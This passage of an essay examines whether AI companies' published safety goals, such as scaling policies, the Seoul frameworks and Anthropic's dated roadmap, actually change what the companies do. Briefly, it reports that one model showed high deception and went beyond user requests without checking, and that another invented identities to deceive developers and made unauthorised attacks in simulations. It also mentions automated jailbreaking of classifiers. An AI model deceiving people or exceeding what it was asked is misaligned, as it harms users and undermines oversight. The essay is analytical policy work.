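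The policy had a smaller effect that is easier to trace. After its first year, Anthropic compared its conduct with the text and reported several lapses. Some tests had left out basic ways to bring out a model's full ability, such as counting the best of several attempts at a task. Anthropic thought this posed little risk, but such omissions can make a dangerous model look safe. If Anthropic had promised only to test its models carefully, it would have had no specific commitments to check its conduct against.

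Anthropic also believes that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish theirs, which they did three and eight months later. That is plausible, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

### The Seoul commitments

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before a third summit in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later.

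Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI (2025) listed its existing framework when it reported on its progress. Excluding these three, nine of 17 companies published a framework, or about 53 per cent.

The deadline probably did affect those nine companies. Meta, Amazon and xAI all published in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But xAI published only a draft, and it took six months to release the final version it had promised within three.

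Publishing a framework was also the easiest part of the agreement, because a company can write one that requires nothing new. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and the best scored 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so criteria that no company could meet can't fully explain the low scores.

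Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) studied whether companies keep their promises, whereas SaferAI's study measures how good the promises are. They took eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards, broke each into specific actions, and searched for public evidence that the companies had carried them out. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect models from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

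The study scores companies only on what they disclose, so a company that scores zero may still protect its models, and it may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. The scores also depend on which promises the researchers include. The White House commitments did not cover the computing power that OpenAI had promised its alignment researchers, so breaking that promise did not lower its score. Neither study can show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing.

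### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

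Scrapping Astra 6.1 had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came the day before OpenAI's annual event for software developers, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to call it a publicity stunt but doubts that it was one, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The drawbacks were limited, though. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

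It is less clear that OpenAI was carrying out a published goal. Jain's reasons concerned how the model was inclined to behave, but the thresholds in OpenAI's framework are based on capabilities. The framework does promise to minimize risks "sufficiently" before deployment, and a model that is both deceptive and skilled at hacking is surely a risk, but the framework sets no maximum for deception. The company's leaders can also reject the advice of the internal group that recommends safeguards.

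On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. For example, it invented identities to deceive software developers. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra met the same standard that its successor failed to meet, or whether OpenAI raised the standard between the two models.

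A published threshold more clearly influenced OpenAI in August, when the company strengthened its safeguards because Astra might be Critical for hacking. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited the attack on Hugging Face, which was embarrassing enough that the company might have acted without a threshold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

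### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap provides the fullest public record of a company setting safety goals and grading itself on them. Anthropic states in its policy that the goals are not "hard commitments", but it hopes they will help with work that conflicts with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The table lists every verdict published in the roadmap and in Anthropic's *Previous goals* up to 19 October 2026.

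| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Set a new goal on customers' data, or announce that there won't be one | Within six weeks of the report | Announced on 5 May that there wouldn't be one |
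| Publish proposals for managing AI risks across the industry | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" in substance, with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in full |
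| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

This is a good record, but much of it comes from the easiest goals. Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would begin the security projects and write the report on data, so it might well have done both without publishing the goals. It had only "moderate confidence" about finding jailbreaks, which it described as a research problem, and it set a fairly clear test for that goal. Its automated system competed with outsiders to jailbreak three generations of classifiers on eight questions. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but another company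 could repeat the comparison.

The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic had promised to search a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document. It did so, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped searching routinely. This may have been sensible, but the search may also have been unable to detect such conflicts. Anthropic could have tested it by planting a few in the data. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended.

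In July, Anthropic had already loosened part of this goal. It moved the start of its 90-day deadline for updating the public constitution from the internal change to the use of a model trained on the new text, and called this a clarification. Its other updates corrected a date and added the security of data centres and computing platforms to a broader goal.

Retiring the goal left the 90-day rule as the only dated target for alignment. Anthropic says it is still thinking about which goals work best for alignment, but the timing is awkward, because it also considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

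The remaining goals are due between 15 December 2026 and 1 July 2027. They include automated investigations of misuse and central records of the company's AI development, both due on 1 January. None of the dates in Anthropic's May version had changed by October. One of the newer goals, due by 15 January, is almost impossible to fail because Anthropic can meet it by publishing either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to make one.

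Anthropic set no further goal on customers' data because it had begun a major project on the subject and thought that other internal processes would put enough pressure on the people doing the work. So the company believes that a dated public goal sometimes adds nothing. It values such goals mainly for work that requires many departments to cooperate, as the Level 3 safeguards did.

### How much six cases can show

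The cases differ in several ways at once.

| Case | Precision | Difficulty | What the company faced if it fell short | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alignment deadline | Exact date, but other researchers decide what counts as solved | Extreme | Criticism | Team dissolved, deadline still to come |
| OpenAI's computing promise | Exact share, no schedule | Low, but costly | Criticism | Far short of the promise when the team dissolved |
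| Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards | Detailed | High, but affordable | Delay to a product, unless it changed the rule | Built |
| Seoul frameworks | Exact date, loose content | Low | Criticism | 12 companies out of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No published limit on deception | Moderate | Criticism, and possibly harm to users | Not released |
| Anthropic's roadmap | Mostly dated | Low to moderate | Criticism | Most goals completed, one retired |

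A task's difficulty affects how much we can learn from whether a company completes it. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that published goals help and that they make no difference. Suppose also that a company would complete a certain easy task 80 per cent of the time without a helpful goal and 95 per cent of the time with one. For a hard task, the figures are 10 and 40 per cent. If the company completes the easy task, the person should raise the chance that published goals help from 50 to about 54 per cent; if it fails, they should lower it to 20 per cent. For the hard task, they should raise it to 80 per cent after a success or lower it to 40 per cent after a failure.

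| Type of goal | If the company meets it | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 54% | 20% |
| Hard | 80% | 40% |

Meeting an easy goal is therefore weak evidence that published goals work, while missing one is strong evidence that they don't. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a company would probably do the easy task anyway and probably fail at the hard one. Anthropic's report on data retention should be treated as weak evidence that published goals work, and OpenAI's broken promise of computing power as strong evidence that they don't. Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards are the best evidence that they do.

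Those two cases differ most clearly in the consequence of falling short. Anthropic's rule required a product to wait for the safeguard, whereas OpenAI could keep launching products while its alignment team went without chips. This fits the argument that if-then commitments work by giving companies a commercial reason to finish safety work. But the companies also had different leaders and different costs, OpenAI had just been through a boardroom crisis, and six cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

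These examples are also not a fair sample. We know about the computing promise because people inside OpenAI talked to a journalist, and about the classifiers because Anthropic was proud of them. Companies may have quietly met or forgotten many other goals.

### Goals that only need to reassure

A missed goal, which has so far counted as a failure, may still serve the company's purpose in publishing it. The company might want to calm the public, attract staff or persuade legislators to wait, and it can do all of this without achieving the goal. OpenAI received publicity and job applications as soon as it announced its alignment team, while the computing power it had promised was due over four years. A manager who cared only about those early benefits could have considered the promise a success even when the team dissolved.

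There is no good evidence that OpenAI's leaders planned this, and Leike's complaints suggest that he, at least, took the promise seriously. Researchers can sincerely mean a goal that is also useful publicity for the managers who approve it.

A goal can also defeat itself by reassuring people. Suppose a proposed law that would force developers to build a safeguard has a 40 per cent chance of passing. The developers promise to build the safeguard voluntarily, so legislators drop the law. If such promises lead to the safeguard only 30 per cent of the time, the promise has made the safeguard less likely, though the developers might still be pleased with the outcome.

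After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted a voluntary safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly. The programme had no explicit penalties at the time. The study is better evidence than anyone has about AI because it includes companies that made no promise, though members may have differed from non-members in ways it missed.

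California and the European Union now have rules about AI companies' frameworks, so if the companies published them to prevent regulation, they had limited success. A cynic could reply that these laws mostly require what the largest companies were already doing, and may have displaced stricter ones. Anthropic says it wanted laws of this kind all along, and the laws are consistent with both accounts.

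Critics of Anthropic's current policy think it gives the company too much discretion. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. Williams and Freund describe the roadmap as partly compensating for the commitments that Anthropic dropped. Goals that the company can retire whenever it likes compensate only modestly, although a nonbinding goal may still help a team that already wants to reach it.

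### Telling the two purposes apart

The most direct evidence is how a company allocates money and staff after public attention fades. OpenAI sets its computing budgets every quarter, so its records would show whether the alignment team's share rose after the announcement and how far it fell short of the goal. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have no reason to change its budget.

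If a company published goals to reassure people, we would also expect it to announce its successes and drop its missed goals without comment. Anthropic keeps the old wording of its goals online and admitted that it had done less testing than it intended, which counts in its favour. It also announced that it was retiring its alignment goal on the same day as several successes. The timing could have made the retirement less noticeable, but it may only mean that Anthropic updates the page in batches.

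Outside checks would help too, because a company benefits from having its mistakes found if it wants to reach its goal, but not if it only wants to look safe. Even a sincere company will hide some details for security, but it could show them to a few trusted reviewers. If it refused even that, people would have reason to be suspicious.

None of this would show how much difference publication makes. Developers could measure that with an experiment in which they list similar safety tasks, publish a random half as dated goals, and give the other half the same deadlines internally. If they finished 70 per cent of the published tasks and 50 per cent of the others, publication would be the likely reason. They would need about 93 tasks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. That is far more than Anthropic's roadmap has ever contained, so several companies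 would have to take part. An auditor would also have to hold the unpublished list from the start, so that no company could later leave out tasks it had failed to finish.
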